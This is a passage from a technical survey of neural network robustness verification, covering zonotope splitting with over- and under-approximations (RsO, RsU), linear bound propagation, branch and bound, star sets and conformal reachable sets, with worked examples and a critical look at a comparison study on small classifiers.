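If the right-hand side is −1 or less, the condition removes nothing. Otherwise it restricts βⱼ to a shorter interval that ends at 1 and has half-length αⱼ = u_d/(2g_{j,d}). To rescale the coefficient to [−1, 1], the program multiplies the generator by this half-length and moves the centre by the interval's midpoint times the old generator. These are the factor and shift that RsO uses. Negative components and negative pieces work the same way with the signs reversed.

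So RsO amounts to narrowing the interval of each coefficient. It is sound because it removes only values that no point of the piece uses, so every point of the piece stays in the new zonotope. Setting the negative coordinates to 0 then gives a set that contains the true image of the piece. The linear steps are exact, so the same argument holds at each layer, and the final zonotopes together contain the whole reachable set.

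For the positive piece of the example, the condition on β₂ is

β₂ ≥ 1 − 4.5/3 = −0.5.

The new interval, [−0.5, 1], has midpoint 0.25 and half-length 0.75, so the centre moves from (6, 1) to (6.5, 1.75) and the second generator shrinks from (2, 3) to (1.5, 2.25). The other two coefficients keep their full range. The second coordinate now ranges from −1 to 4.5.

It still reaches −1 because RsO narrows each coefficient separately. In the positive piece, β₂ can be −0.5 only if β₃ is 1, but the new zonotope also allows β₂ to be −0.5 when β₃ is −1. RsO treats the whole piece as positive, so it does not set this coordinate to 0, and the negative values pass to the next layer.

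For the negative piece, β₂ can be at most −1 + 2.5/3, or about −0.167, so the second generator is multiplied by 0.417. Before projection, the zonotope reaches 1 in the second coordinate, but setting that coordinate to 0 removes this error. This leaves a segment on the axis from 1 to 8.67, which in this case is the exact image.

With several unstable neurons, more than one condition can shorten the same interval. RsO uses only the condition that shortens it most. If one neuron's condition raises the interval's lower bound and another's lowers the upper bound, RsO applies only one of these changes, although both are valid. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses a similar rule that keeps both, and applies it repeatedly because narrowing one interval can help narrow the others.

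Treating the coefficients separately loses some precision, but perhaps not much in practice. Koller and colleagues compared their narrowing rule with exact bounds from linear programs on 45 problems from the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu. Both versions solved all 45. The exact version needed an average of 277.0 subproblems and 823 seconds, and the approximate one 277.6 subproblems and 1 second. These networks have only five inputs, so the comparison is weak evidence for how the rule would perform on images.

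### The inner approximation

For each quadrant, RsU looks for a zonotope that lies entirely inside the piece. The largest such zonotope would be ideal, but a zonotope's volume is slow to compute, and even deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is hard in general. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe that problem as coNP-hard, so under standard assumptions no fast method can solve every case.

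Kopetzki and Günnemann avoid both difficulties by again allowing only shortened copies of the original generators. RsU chooses a half-length αᵢ and a midpoint δᵢ for the interval of each coefficient. It maximises Σαᵢ, which stands in for the volume, under these conditions:

- |δᵢ| ≤ 1 − αᵢ, so each new interval stays inside [−1, 1];
- the lower limit of every coordinate that should be positive is at least 0;
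- the upper limit of every coordinate that should be negative is at most 0.

The new centre is c + Σδᵢgᵢ and the new generators are αᵢgᵢ. All these conditions are therefore linear in the unknowns, so a standard solver can find the best values. If no solution exists, the quadrant contains no points and RsU skips it.

The soundness argument is similar to the one for RsO. The first condition keeps the new zonotope inside the old one, and the other two keep it inside the quadrant. ReLU can therefore be applied exactly by setting the negative coordinates to 0, and every resulting point is a true output of the layer. Repeating this for each layer gives only outputs that some input in the perturbation set produces.

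In the example, the positive piece must satisfy v₂ ≥ 0 for every allowed combination of β₂ and β₃. The solver keeps the short third generator at full length and scales the second by 0.583, so β₂ runs from about −0.167 to 1. For the negative piece, the factor is 0.25 and β₂ runs from −1 to −0.5. This gives a segment from 1 to 8 on the axis, while the true segment continues to 8.67.

| Set after ReLU | Range of β₂ | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
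|---|---|---|---|
| Positive piece, exact | Depends on β₃ | 2 to 11 | 0 to 4.5 |
| Positive piece, RsO | −0.5 to 1 | 2 to 11 | −1 to 4.5 |
| Positive piece, RsU | −0.167 to 1 | 2.67 to 11 | 0 to 4.5 |
| Negative piece, exact | Depends on β₃ | 1 to 8.67 | 0 |
| Negative piece, RsO | −1 to −0.167 | 1 to 8.67 | 0 |
| Negative piece, RsU | −1 to −0.5 | 1 to 8 | 0 |
| Single zonotope (Singh and colleagues) | −1 to 1 | 1 to 11 | −1.61 to 4.5 |

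Between −0.5 and −0.167, the sign of v₂ depends on β₃. RsO includes this band in both pieces, and RsU leaves it out of both. In this example, RsU's positive zonotope covers about 99% of the true piece by area, while RsO's is 21% too large. In a deep network, these errors accumulate over the layers.

### Reading off robustness

After the last layer, the program has a collection of zonotopes in the space of class scores. For the correct class y and a rival k, the smallest margin over the whole collection is

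score_k = min over all zonotopes of ( c_y − c_k − Σᵢ |g_{i,y} − g_{i,k}| ).

As with the linear classifiers earlier, this is the margin at the centre minus the most that the coefficients can reduce it. Subtracting the two components of a generator before taking the absolute value matters because a change that raises both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged.

A positive score for every rival class on RsO's outer set proves robustness, and a negative score for any rival class on even one zonotope in RsU's inner set proves that a counterexample exists.

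Adding a final layer to the example lets us compare the methods' verdicts. The two outputs after ReLU are r₁ and r₂. The correct class scores r₁ + r₂ + t, where t is a constant, and its rival scores −r₂, so the margin is r₁ + 2r₂ + t. Its true minimum is 1 + t, at the point (1, 0). The table gives the lowest margin each method computes for three values of t.

| t | Exact | RsU | RsO | Single zonotope | What the methods establish |
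|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.71 | RsO proves robustness |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.71 | Nothing, though the classifier is robust |
| −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −4.21 | RsU proves that a counterexample exists |

RsO does better than the single zonotope here, but a different final layer reverses the order. Suppose the margin is 8.9 − r₁ + r₂, whose true minimum is about 0.23. The single zonotope gives a lower bound of 0.15, which proves that the margin stays positive, while RsO gives −0.1 and leaves the case undecided. RsO's bound is looser because its positive piece contains the point (8, −1), which lies outside the single zonotope. Kopetzki and Günnemann show that their outer sets are always at least as tight as those of an older zonotope method by Timon Gehr and colleagues. The example shows that this guarantee does not extend to the relaxation of Singh and colleagues.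 A certifier could run both methods and accept a proof from either.

When RsU finds a negative margin, we can also recover an actual counterexample, because each point in an inner zonotope has known coefficients and each shortened interval corresponds to part of an original one. For t = −2, the worst point maps back to β₁ = β₂ = β₃ = −1, and running the layer on these values confirms the margin of −1.

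An outer set can also suggest counterexamples. Koller and colleagues take the coefficients that give the worst margin in the enclosure, discard the ones added at ReLU steps, and run the network on the input given by the rest. This input may not be misclassified, but testing it takes only one run.

### The cost of splitting

Relaxing every unstable neuron produces one zonotope per layer, and the total work grows polynomially with the size of the network. Splitting can double the number of zonotopes at every unstable neuron. A layer with 150 unstable neurons has 2^150 sign patterns, or about 1.4 × 10^45, and the next layer can split each resulting piece again. An advantage of RsO and RsU is that they only rescale existing generators, so the zonotopes don't gain generators as they pass through the network.

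Many of the quadrants may be empty. Each unstable neuron divides the space of coefficients with a flat boundary, and n such boundaries in d dimensions create only on the order of n^d regions, according to a classical result that Froese and colleagues cite. With 50 unstable neurons and five generators, at most about 2.4 million of the 10^15 sign patterns can occur. A pure brightness shift has one generator, so 50 neurons can cut the segment into at most 51 pieces. An L∞ ball over the same pixels has one generator per pixel, so a coupled set with few generators can be much easier to split.

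For larger d, the growth is probably unavoidable in general. Froese and colleagues study whether a ReLU network can ever produce a positive output, a basic form of the verification problem. They prove that listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The result covers exact answers on the hardest networks. Approximate methods avoid this limit by sometimes returning no answer, and trained networks may be easier than the worst case.

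Kopetzki and Günnemann therefore allow a limit on the number of zonotopes. A limit can apply to the pieces made from one zonotope in a single layer or to the total number in use. The two approximations have to respect it differently:

- RsO cannot drop a nonempty piece, since the missing outputs might include a misclassification. It has to cover several pieces with one larger zonotope.
- RsU can simply drop small pieces. What remains still consists of true outputs, though the dropped pieces may have contained the only counterexamples.

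Either way the answers stay sound, but more cases remain undecided. A tight limit removes most of the benefit of splitting, so results for RsO and RsU on larger networks depend on the limit as well as on the approximations.

Another option is to split only when an attempt that needs less computation has failed, and to discard safe inputs first. Koller and colleagues discard them by assuming that a counterexample exists. This assumption puts a linear condition on the coefficients of the output zonotope. They remove all input coefficient values that cannot satisfy it, then pass the smaller input set through the network again.

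This settles the undecided case in the table, t = −0.5, without any splitting. In the single zonotope, the margin is

8.393 + 3β₁ + 5.857β₂ + 0.643β₃ + 1.607β₄.

For this to be 0 or less, β₂ must be at most −0.537, even if β₁, β₃ and β₄ are all −1, the value that lowers the margin most.

With β₂ in this range, v₂ is at most −0.11, so the neuron always outputs 0. The margin on the smaller set is exactly 6 + 3β₁ + 2β₂ − 0.5, which is never below 0.5. This contradicts the assumption, so no counterexample exists.

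On ACAS Xu, this step reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. The longest run time fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, but the average rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds because each round of narrowing takes time.

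## Other certifiers and other ways to enclose the outputs

The alternatives to zonotope methods either pass other shapes through the network or work backwards from the margin. They too differ mainly in how they handle unstable neurons, but they also differ in which perturbation sets they accept without conversion.

### Linear bound propagation

Let v be the input of an unstable neuron with range [l, u], and let r = ReLU(v). Linear bound propagation replaces this equation with two lines:

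αv ≤ r ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. Setting α = u/(u − l) makes the lines parallel, which gives the single-zonotope relaxation. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which lets the lower line have a different slope from the upper line. The CROWN method of Huan Zhang and colleagues also allows this.

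Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure that these methods share. The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where an output r has a positive coefficient, the program substitutes the lower line, and where the coefficient is negative, the upper line. This gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the neurons' inputs v, which are themselves linear functions of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the substitution for every layer leads back to the input:

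m(x) ≥ w·x + b for every x in S.

The smallest value of w·x + b on S is then a lower bound on the margin. The ranges [l, u] can come from the same procedure, applied first to each hidden neuron.

The two-neuron example from the previous section shows how much the slope matters. In that example, v₁ = 6 + 3β₁ + 2β₂ is always positive, and v₂ = 1 + 3β₂ + 0.5β₃ ranges from −2.5 to 4.5. The table gives the lower bounds for two of the example's final layers.

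| Lower slope α | Margin r₁ + 2r₂ − 0.5 | Margin 8.9 − r₁ + r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −2.1 |
| 0.643 (single zonotope) | −2.71 | 0.15 |
| 0.667 | −2.83 | 0.23 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −0.6 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.23 |

DeepPoly picks slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here it picks 1, which proves neither margin positive. The best slope is 0 for the first margin and two thirds for the second, so no fixed slope is best for both. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every slope in the permitted range is valid, so the bound is sound whenever the program stops.

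Wong and Kolter derived such bounds from the dual of a linear program, where any feasible choice of dual variables gives a valid lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the dual cannot give a tighter bound than the original relaxation.

The last step only requires the minimum of a linear function on S, so the method also works when S is not a norm ball. For a zonotope, computing the minimum again takes one absolute value per generator. For an L2 ball of radius ε around c, the minimum is w·c + b − ε‖w‖₂. For a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, it can be found with a linear program. Salman and colleagues assume only that S is convex. But for the bounds to benefit from the shape of S, the program should also use S itself when it computes the hidden neurons' ranges.

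Actual software can be less flexible. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) and *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) both describe the input set of α,β-CROWN, the best-known verifier of this type, as a box, so a zonotope has to be entered through an added input layer. *Fit-LRP* (2026) fits the linear bounds to polytopes, which avoids the extra points that an enclosing box would include. Its exact optimisation of the final bound greatly reduced the number of subproblems in tests on control systems, but the linear programs still run only on CPUs.

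### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Better slopes can improve the bounds only up to a point. The tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU is the triangle

r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

Suppose the margin in the example is r₁ − r₂ − 0.4. Its true minimum is 0.1, but the triangle gives a lower bound of −0.04. At β₁ = β₂ = −1 and β₃ = 1, v₂ is −1.5 and ReLU outputs 0, while the triangle allows any output up to 0.643. The lower slope doesn't affect this bound, which uses the upper line because r₂ has a negative coefficient.

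Salman and colleagues measured this kind of loss in trained networks. They applied the triangle to every unstable neuron and solved the resulting linear programs exactly, which took more than 22 years of processor time. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and some trained for robustness. For each network, they compared the largest L∞ radius they could certify with the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample.

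The exact solutions improved only slightly on the much faster bounds of Wong and Kolter. The radius from PGD was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proved radius. If PGD missed nearby counterexamples, that could explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the relaxation was also far from the true error rate where a complete verifier supplied it.

The theory applies to any convex perturbation set, but the experiments use only L∞ balls. They don't test brightness shifts, which have one free parameter and may leave fewer neurons unstable, which would reduce the loss.

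The limit applies to methods that relax one neuron at a time. Later methods relax several neurons together, or use the fact that a neuron's input is a weighted sum of many numbers with known ranges. Others add semidefinite constraints, which restrict products of neuron values as well as the values themselves. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends one such method, SDP-CROWN, from L2 balls to general norm balls. If the network's input set is an ellipsoid, the set of inputs to the first layer's ReLUs is also an ellipsoid, and the method represents it exactly.

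### Branch and bound

Splitting an undecided problem into cases also removes the loss. For the margin r₁ − r₂ − 0.4, the program can consider v₂ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≤ 0 separately. When v₂ ≥ 0, r₂ equals v₂ and the margin is

4.6 + 3β₁ − β₂ − 0.5β₃,

which is at least 0.1. When v₂ ≤ 0, r₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.6. The two cases together prove what the triangle could not.

The program also has to use the condition that defines each case. Take the margin r₁ + 2r₂ − 0.5 in the case v₂ ≥ 0, where it equals

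7.5 + 3β₁ + 8β₂ + β₃.

The minimum of this expression over all permitted coefficients is −4.5, but v₂ is −2.5 there, and this case requires v₂ ≥ 0. β-CROWN corrects this by subtracting γv₂ from the expression, with γ ≥ 0. Since γv₂ is never negative in this case, the result is still a lower bound on the margin. With γ = 8/3, the β₂ terms cancel and the bound rises to 1.5, the true minimum. In a real network, the program finds good values for γ and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

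α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. If bound propagation leaves a problem undecided, the program splits it, bounds each part and discards the parts it has proved safe. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. For a ReLU network the splitting would eventually settle every case, at least in exact arithmetic, because the network is linear once every neuron has a fixed sign.

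A program can split the input set instead of the neurons. For a pure brightness shift, this means halving an interval, and each half leaves fewer neurons unstable. With 784 independent noise coefficients, halving each one once would produce 2^784 parts, so splitting neurons is more promising. The description of the perturbation set therefore affects the search as well as the bounds.

Other additions reduce the number of parts. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints that arise during the search to shrink the input region and tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. NeuralSAT, which Ladner and colleagues include in their competition, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it proves that no counterexample has a certain combination of neuron signs, it records that combination and avoids it in later branches.

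### Mixed-integer encodings

The mixed-integer programs of Tjeng and colleagues leave the splitting to a general-purpose solver. The 0-or-1 variable z of each unstable neuron enters through the constraints

r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ uz, r ≤ v − l(1 − z).

These constraints force r = v when z is 1 and r = 0 when z is 0. Letting z take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the triangle, so the solver starts from the same relaxation as the methods above and then branches on z.

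Polytopes need no conversion, because their constraints can be added directly to the program. The difficulty is running time. Salman and colleagues note that exact verification is fast for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method and much slower for ordinary ones. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) tried an encoding on small networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons, and the solver did not finish within 90 seconds even with 80 binary variables. The property being verified concerned the network's derivative, which requires extra constraints, and the region covered the whole input domain. The result is therefore more a warning about large input sets than a measure of running time on robustness problems.

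### Star sets and exact reachability

RsO and RsU approximate the pieces of a split zonotope because the pieces are usually not zonotopes. A star set avoids this by attaching linear constraints to the coefficients:

x = c + Σ βᵢvᵢ, with Cβ ≤ d.

The vectors vᵢ serve as generators. A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, show that every bounded convex polyhedron is a star, so stars can represent a much larger class of perturbation sets than zonotopes can.

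Suppose, for example, that lighting may vary across an image, but only gradually. The constraint |βⱼ − βₖ| ≤ 0.1 for each pair of neighbouring pixels describes this. A star can include the constraint exactly, but a zonotope can in general only enclose the resulting set. The competition's standard format for stating properties could not express linear arithmetic constraints until version 2.0, which Ladner and colleagues introduced there in 2026, so developers had little reason to support such sets in their tools.

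A linear layer transforms the centre and the vectors and leaves the constraints alone. To split at an unstable neuron, the program adds one constraint to each copy of the star. In the running example, the positive piece is the original zonotope with the extra condition

3β₂ + 0.5β₃ ≥ −1.

This describes the piece exactly, without the extra points in RsO's version or the gaps in RsU's. The program leaves the positive copy unchanged and sets the neuron's coordinate to 0 in the other. Applying the method to every neuron gives the exact reachable set of a ReLU network as a union of stars.

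The coefficients still refer to the original input, so the stars also identify every counterexample in the perturbation set. For the margin r₁ + 2r₂ − 2 from the previous section, the counterexamples are the inputs with 3β₁ + 2β₂ < −4, about 2% of the set.

The number of stars can again double at every unstable neuron, although Tran and colleagues report far fewer in practice. Each step is also slower than with plain zonotopes, because finding each neuron's range requires solving a linear program.

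An older exact method, used by Xiang and colleagues, describes each polyhedron by its half-spaces, {x : Ax ≤ b}. This form makes it easy to add a constraint but hard to apply a linear layer y = Wx + a. If W is invertible, the new half-spaces are AW⁻¹(y − a) ≤ b. But most layers are not invertible, and neither is the step that sets a neuron to 0. In those cases the program must either eliminate variables, which can produce many more constraints, or list the polyhedron's corners. An L∞ ball over 784 pixels has about 10^236 corners. Stars instead place the constraints on coefficients, so a linear layer leaves them unchanged.

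Tran and colleagues compared these methods on ACAS Xu. On a multi-core machine, their exact star method was more than 70 times faster than an earlier polyhedron-based one and about 19 times faster on average than Reluplex, an early complete solver. Reluplex is slow by current standards, and results on ACAS Xu are again weak evidence about performance on images.

They also propose an approximate version that keeps one star per layer. For each unstable neuron, it adds a coefficient and the three inequalities of the triangle. They reimplemented zonotopes and DeepPoly in their own program, NNV, and the approximate version proved ACAS Xu properties that those two methods could not. It was also 118 times faster than Reluplex on average. The approximate version solves the triangle relaxation with linear programs, so Salman and colleagues' limit also applies to it.

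For convolutional networks, the same research group developed ImageStars, in which the centre and the vectors are images. A convolution can then be applied to each image separately, without writing the layer as a large matrix. A uniform brightness change can be represented by one image of constant value with one coefficient. Ladner and colleagues describe nnenum as a current program that uses this representation and starts with coarser approximations to save time.

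Constrained zonotopes, mentioned in the previous section, are closely related to stars. Debbas and colleagues credit *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) with extending them from equality to inequality constraints. The two constraints added for each unstable neuron cut the parallelogram of the zonotope relaxation down to the triangle that stars use. CLAD, by Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026), is another constrained abstract domain. An abstract domain is any family of sets that a verifier can pass through a network in this way. Constraints help with coupled inputs whenever the coupling limits the combinations of coefficients, as in the gradual lighting example. A plain brightness shift doesn't need them, since a single generator describes it.

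### Certifiers that also enclose the reachable set

Bound propagation methods such as CROWN also enclose the reachable set, although researchers usually call CROWN a "certifier" and use "reachability analysis" for zonotope and star methods. Bound propagation can compute a lower bound on any weighted sum of the outputs, q·f(x). Each bound defines a half-space that contains all the outputs, and the intersection of several half-spaces is an over-approximation of the reachable set. A robustness proof requires bounds only for the directions q that correspond to margins, so the program computes only those bounds.

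*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) compares the methods' enclosures directly. On four-layer networks trained on a simple mathematical function, every method's enclosure was at most 17% larger than the set of sampled outputs. Zonotope propagation took about an eighth of CROWN's time and less than a six-hundredth of α-CROWN's. On eight-layer networks, α-CROWN gave the tightest bounds. The networks' weights were restricted in sign, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary classifiers.

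Current programs mix the traditions. Ladner and colleagues describe vibecheck, which combines bound propagation, zonotopes, stars, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's slope optimisation with branch and bound. The distinction still matters for what a program returns. Exact stars and RsU can prove that misclassified outputs exist, which a lower bound on the margin cannot. A set of outputs is also useful when another component, such as a controller's model of a vehicle, takes the whole set as its next input.

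### Regions of proven counterexamples

Certifiers can also prove that a classifier fails everywhere in a region. PARADE, the method Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues present in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2022), uses attacks and sampling to propose a region, then adjusts and shrinks it until a certifier can prove that every point in it is misclassified.

For one rival class k, the proof requires an upper bound on the margin instead of a lower one:

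max m_k(x) < 0 over all x in the region.

In the example with margin r₁ + 2r₂ − 2, an attack might find the point where all three coefficients are −1. That point lies in the box where β₁ ranges from −1 to −0.85, β₂ ranges from −1 to −0.8, and β₃ is free. The second neuron is off throughout this box, so the margin is 4 + 3β₁ + 2β₂, which is at most −0.15. Every point of the box is therefore a counterexample. The box covers about 0.75% of the perturbation set, while the exact stars identify 2%, but the program finds the box without splitting the rest of the set.

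A region of rotation or lighting parameters that causes misclassification is more informative than a single misclassified image, which might depend on a pixel pattern that no camera would reproduce. The region shows that the failure persists under small changes to those parameters. However, PARADE cannot prove that a classifier is robust.

### Conformal reachable sets

Deterministic enclosures may be too slow or too loose to use on very large networks. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a probability statement based on conformal inference, a statistical method that sets a threshold from a sample. The paper covers segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. For a street scene of 720 by 960 pixels and 12 classes, these networks produce about 8.3 million scores.

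The basic method draws inputs at random from the perturbation set and runs the network on them. One batch of outputs supplies a centre c and a scale τₖ for each score k. For each output y in a second batch, the program computes

R = maxₖ |yₖ − cₖ|/τₖ,

the largest deviation of any score from the centre, measured on that score's scale. It then sorts the m values of R and takes the ℓ-th smallest, R_ℓ. The conformal reachable set is the box in which each score lies within τₖR_ℓ of its centre.

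In their main experiments, Hashemi and colleagues use m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999. With 99.7% confidence over the random draw of the calibration sample, the set then contains at least 99.9% of the outputs that new random inputs would produce. If a fixed box missed 0.1% of outputs, 8,000 samples would include eight misses on average, and the chance of one or none would be about 0.3%.

A box fits millions of related scores loosely, so they also build a tighter set. They compress the scores to a few main directions of variation and take the convex hull of up to 4,000 sampled outputs. The conformal step then bounds only the error between the network's actual output and its nearest approximation in the hull. The final set is the hull enlarged by that bound. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score of its original class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

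In one experiment, Hashemi and colleagues darkened randomly selected pixels whose intensity was above 150 out of 255 in every channel. Each channel of each selected pixel was darkened by its own amount, to as low as zero. They used 200 test images and networks of 5 to 15 million parameters, for lung X-rays, retinal scans and street scenes. As they increased the number of darkened pixels, they measured the average share of pixels whose label the method could guarantee. The average time across all the experiments on each network ranged from 5.6 minutes for the X-rays to 18.3 minutes for the street scenes, and depended little on how many pixels changed.

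The experiment is stronger evidence about scale than about lighting. Each selected channel darkens independently, so the perturbation set is a box over those channels. The method would work just as easily with a set that couples the channels, because it only needs to draw samples from the set.

The guarantee also depends on how the program draws the sample images, here uniformly, and it allows counterexamples. For the balanced linear classifier from the theory section, the L∞ ball of radius 0.21 contains an image with a margin of −0.646. But if every pixel changes by an independent random amount, uniform between −0.21 and 0.21, the margin averages 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.034. A sample of 8,000 such images would almost certainly contain no failure, so the conformal set would indicate that the classifier is robust, which is true for random noise but not for the worst case.

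The two are closer when there are few parameters. The one-sided classifier fails for about 18% of brightness shifts drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, so sampling would quickly reveal the problem. A narrow range of failing shifts could still lie within the 0.1% that the guarantee does not cover.

Hashemi and colleagues also compare their basic conformal method with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. On street scenes with L2 perturbations, the conformal method left fewer than 0.08% of pixels undecided, while two smoothing methods left between 5% and 39%. The smoothing guarantee covers every image in the L2 ball, but only for the smoothed network. The conformal guarantee applies to the original network but covers only most randomly drawn images, and this weaker claim may explain much of the difference in undecided pixels.

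## Controlled comparisons on small classifiers

Kopetzki and Günnemann ran the most direct comparison of these methods on coupled sets, testing their own RsO and RsU against established certifiers and gradient attacks on the same small classifiers. All the methods did about equally well on norm balls and boxes, but RsO and RsU did better on coupled sets. Their lead over the attacks is real, though a better attack might close it. The lead over the certifiers is harder to interpret because it may come partly from the form in which the set was given to the certifiers.

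### The classifiers and the input sets

The study used six data sets. Four consist of ordinary measurements and two of images.

| Data set | Classes | Inputs | Hidden layers | Test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5, of 4 neurons each | 30 |
| Wine (chemical analyses) | 3 | 13 | 1 to 5, of 6 neurons each | 30 |
| Breast tissue (electrical measurements) | 6 | 9 | 1 to 3, of 8 neurons each | 30 |
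| Breast cancer (cell measurements) | 2 | 30 | 1 or 2, of 10 neurons each | 86 |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 30 | 1, of 15 neurons | 200 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 30 | 1 of 15 neurons, or 5 of 30 each | 100 |

The networks received 30 numbers for each image instead of its 784 pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA) produced these numbers by finding the 30 patterns along which the images vary most and measuring how strongly each pattern is present in an image.

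Each test point was the centre of three kinds of input set. The "cube" is the L∞ ball. The "box" gives each feature its own range and has the same volume as the cube. The "free" set is the coupled set from the earlier sections, with generators [δI, ε·1], where δ is small and fixed.

Kopetzki and Günnemann explain that for an image, the free set brightens or darkens all pixels at once, which is true when the inputs are pixels. Here the inputs are 30 PCA scores, so the set adds the same amount to every score, which changes the image by a multiple of the sum of the 30 patterns. A real brightness shift changes each score in proportion to the sum of that pattern's pixel values.

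The sign of each pattern is also arbitrary, because a pattern and its negative describe the data equally well and PCA software may return either. The choice changes which images the free set contains. Thirty patterns allow 2^29, or about 537 million, different lines of "simultaneous" change. The image experiments therefore test coupling in general and provide little evidence about lighting. The flower data are easier to interpret, since raising all four measurements together describes a larger flower.

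PCA also affects the box, because the box's widths come from the main directions of variation in the data, and PCA makes those directions the coordinate axes. Unit-length generators along these axes would reproduce the cube. On the image data, the box therefore differs clearly from the cube only if the generators were scaled by the amount of variation, a step missing from the description.

### The rivals and the result

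Four of the five rival methods are incomplete certifiers: Wong and Kolter's method, DeepZ, DeepPoly, and RefineZono, which tightens DeepZ's neuron ranges with linear and mixed-integer programs. The fifth is Xiang and colleagues' exact polyhedron method. The attacks are PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step.

The study counts the test points that each certifier proves robust, and the points for which RsU or each attack finds a misclassification somewhere in the set. Kopetzki and Günnemann graph the results for the cancer, MNIST, iris and Fashion-MNIST classifiers and summarise them as follows.

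| Input set | RsO against the certifiers | RsU against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | Similar | Similar |
| Box | Similar | Slightly better |
| Free | Better | Better |

The written summary for cubes and boxes names DeepZ, DeepPoly and RefineZono but leaves out Wong and Kolter's method.

The networks behind these results were very small. The iris classifier had five layers of 4 neurons, the cancer classifier two layers of 10, and the MNIST classifier one layer of 15. The Fashion-MNIST classifier appears to be the one-layer network used elsewhere in the study, since its stated accuracy of 92% matches that network's, while the five-layer network had 95%. If so, no network in the comparison had more than 20 hidden neurons.

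Running time grew with the number of features, the number of neurons and ε. Kopetzki and Günnemann call their times competitive for small ε and for free sets. They also point out that comparing times is biased, because their methods compute a whole reachable set while the other methods only check robustness.

### The comparison with an exact method

The exact method can be used to count how many cases each approximation gets right, but it ran only on the smallest network, an iris classifier with a single layer of 4 neurons. The table covers cubes around the 29 test flowers that this network classified correctly.

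| ε | RsO: proved robust | RsO: time | RsU: counterexamples | RsU: time | Exact: proved robust | Exact: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 29 | 0.47 ms | 0 | 0.46 ms | 28 | 14.68 ms |
| 0.005 | 29 | 0.46 ms | 0 | 0.47 ms | 28 | 14.56 ms |
| 0.01 | 29 | 0.47 ms | 0 | 0.46 ms | 28 | 14.61 ms |
| 0.02 | 29 | 0.58 ms | 0 | 2.40 ms | – | over 3 days |

The exact method proved robustness for one fewer flower because it failed to solve an optimisation problem for that flower, so the methods do not disagree about robustness here. The cases were also easy, as the times of RsO and RsU barely change up to ε = 0.01, which suggests that few neurons, if any, were unstable. With no unstable neurons, all three methods compute the same set.

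The three-day run looks like strong evidence that exact computation is infeasible, and Kopetzki and Günnemann conclude roughly the same. They attribute the difficulty to describing polyhedra by half-spaces, since applying ReLU to that description takes exponential time, and infer that the reachable set has to be approximated.

Exponential growth can't explain much in a network with four hidden neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, which gives at most 16 combinations. Within each combination the margin is linear, so its minimum comes from a linear program with four variables. With two rival classes, there are at most 32 such programs per flower, and an ordinary solver can finish them all in well under a second. Something in the implementation must have gone wrong or scaled very badly. The tested version included a fix for a library bug, which, according to the paper, made it slower than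 originally reported. Exact star sets avoid the half-space problem, so the result doesn't carry over to exact methods in general.

### Why RsO led on the free sets

Neither the preprint nor Kopetzki and Günnemann's 2021 article in *Machine Learning* explains how the free set was given to the rival certifiers. It may have been entered as a zonotope or through an added linear layer, in which case the certifiers worked on the same problem as RsO. Or the certifiers may have been given the smallest box around the set.

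As the theory section showed, an enclosing box can make a robust classifier look fragile even when there is no ReLU to approximate, and the effect here could be large. Suppose the margin is linear in 30 features, with 17 weights of +1 and 13 of −1, and equals 1.5 at the test point. With δ = 0.01, a perfect certifier given the free set proves robustness up to ε = 0.3, but the same certifier given the box proves it only up to ε = 0.04. If RsO was given the free set and the other certifiers were given the box, a large part of RsO's lead is due to the input format.

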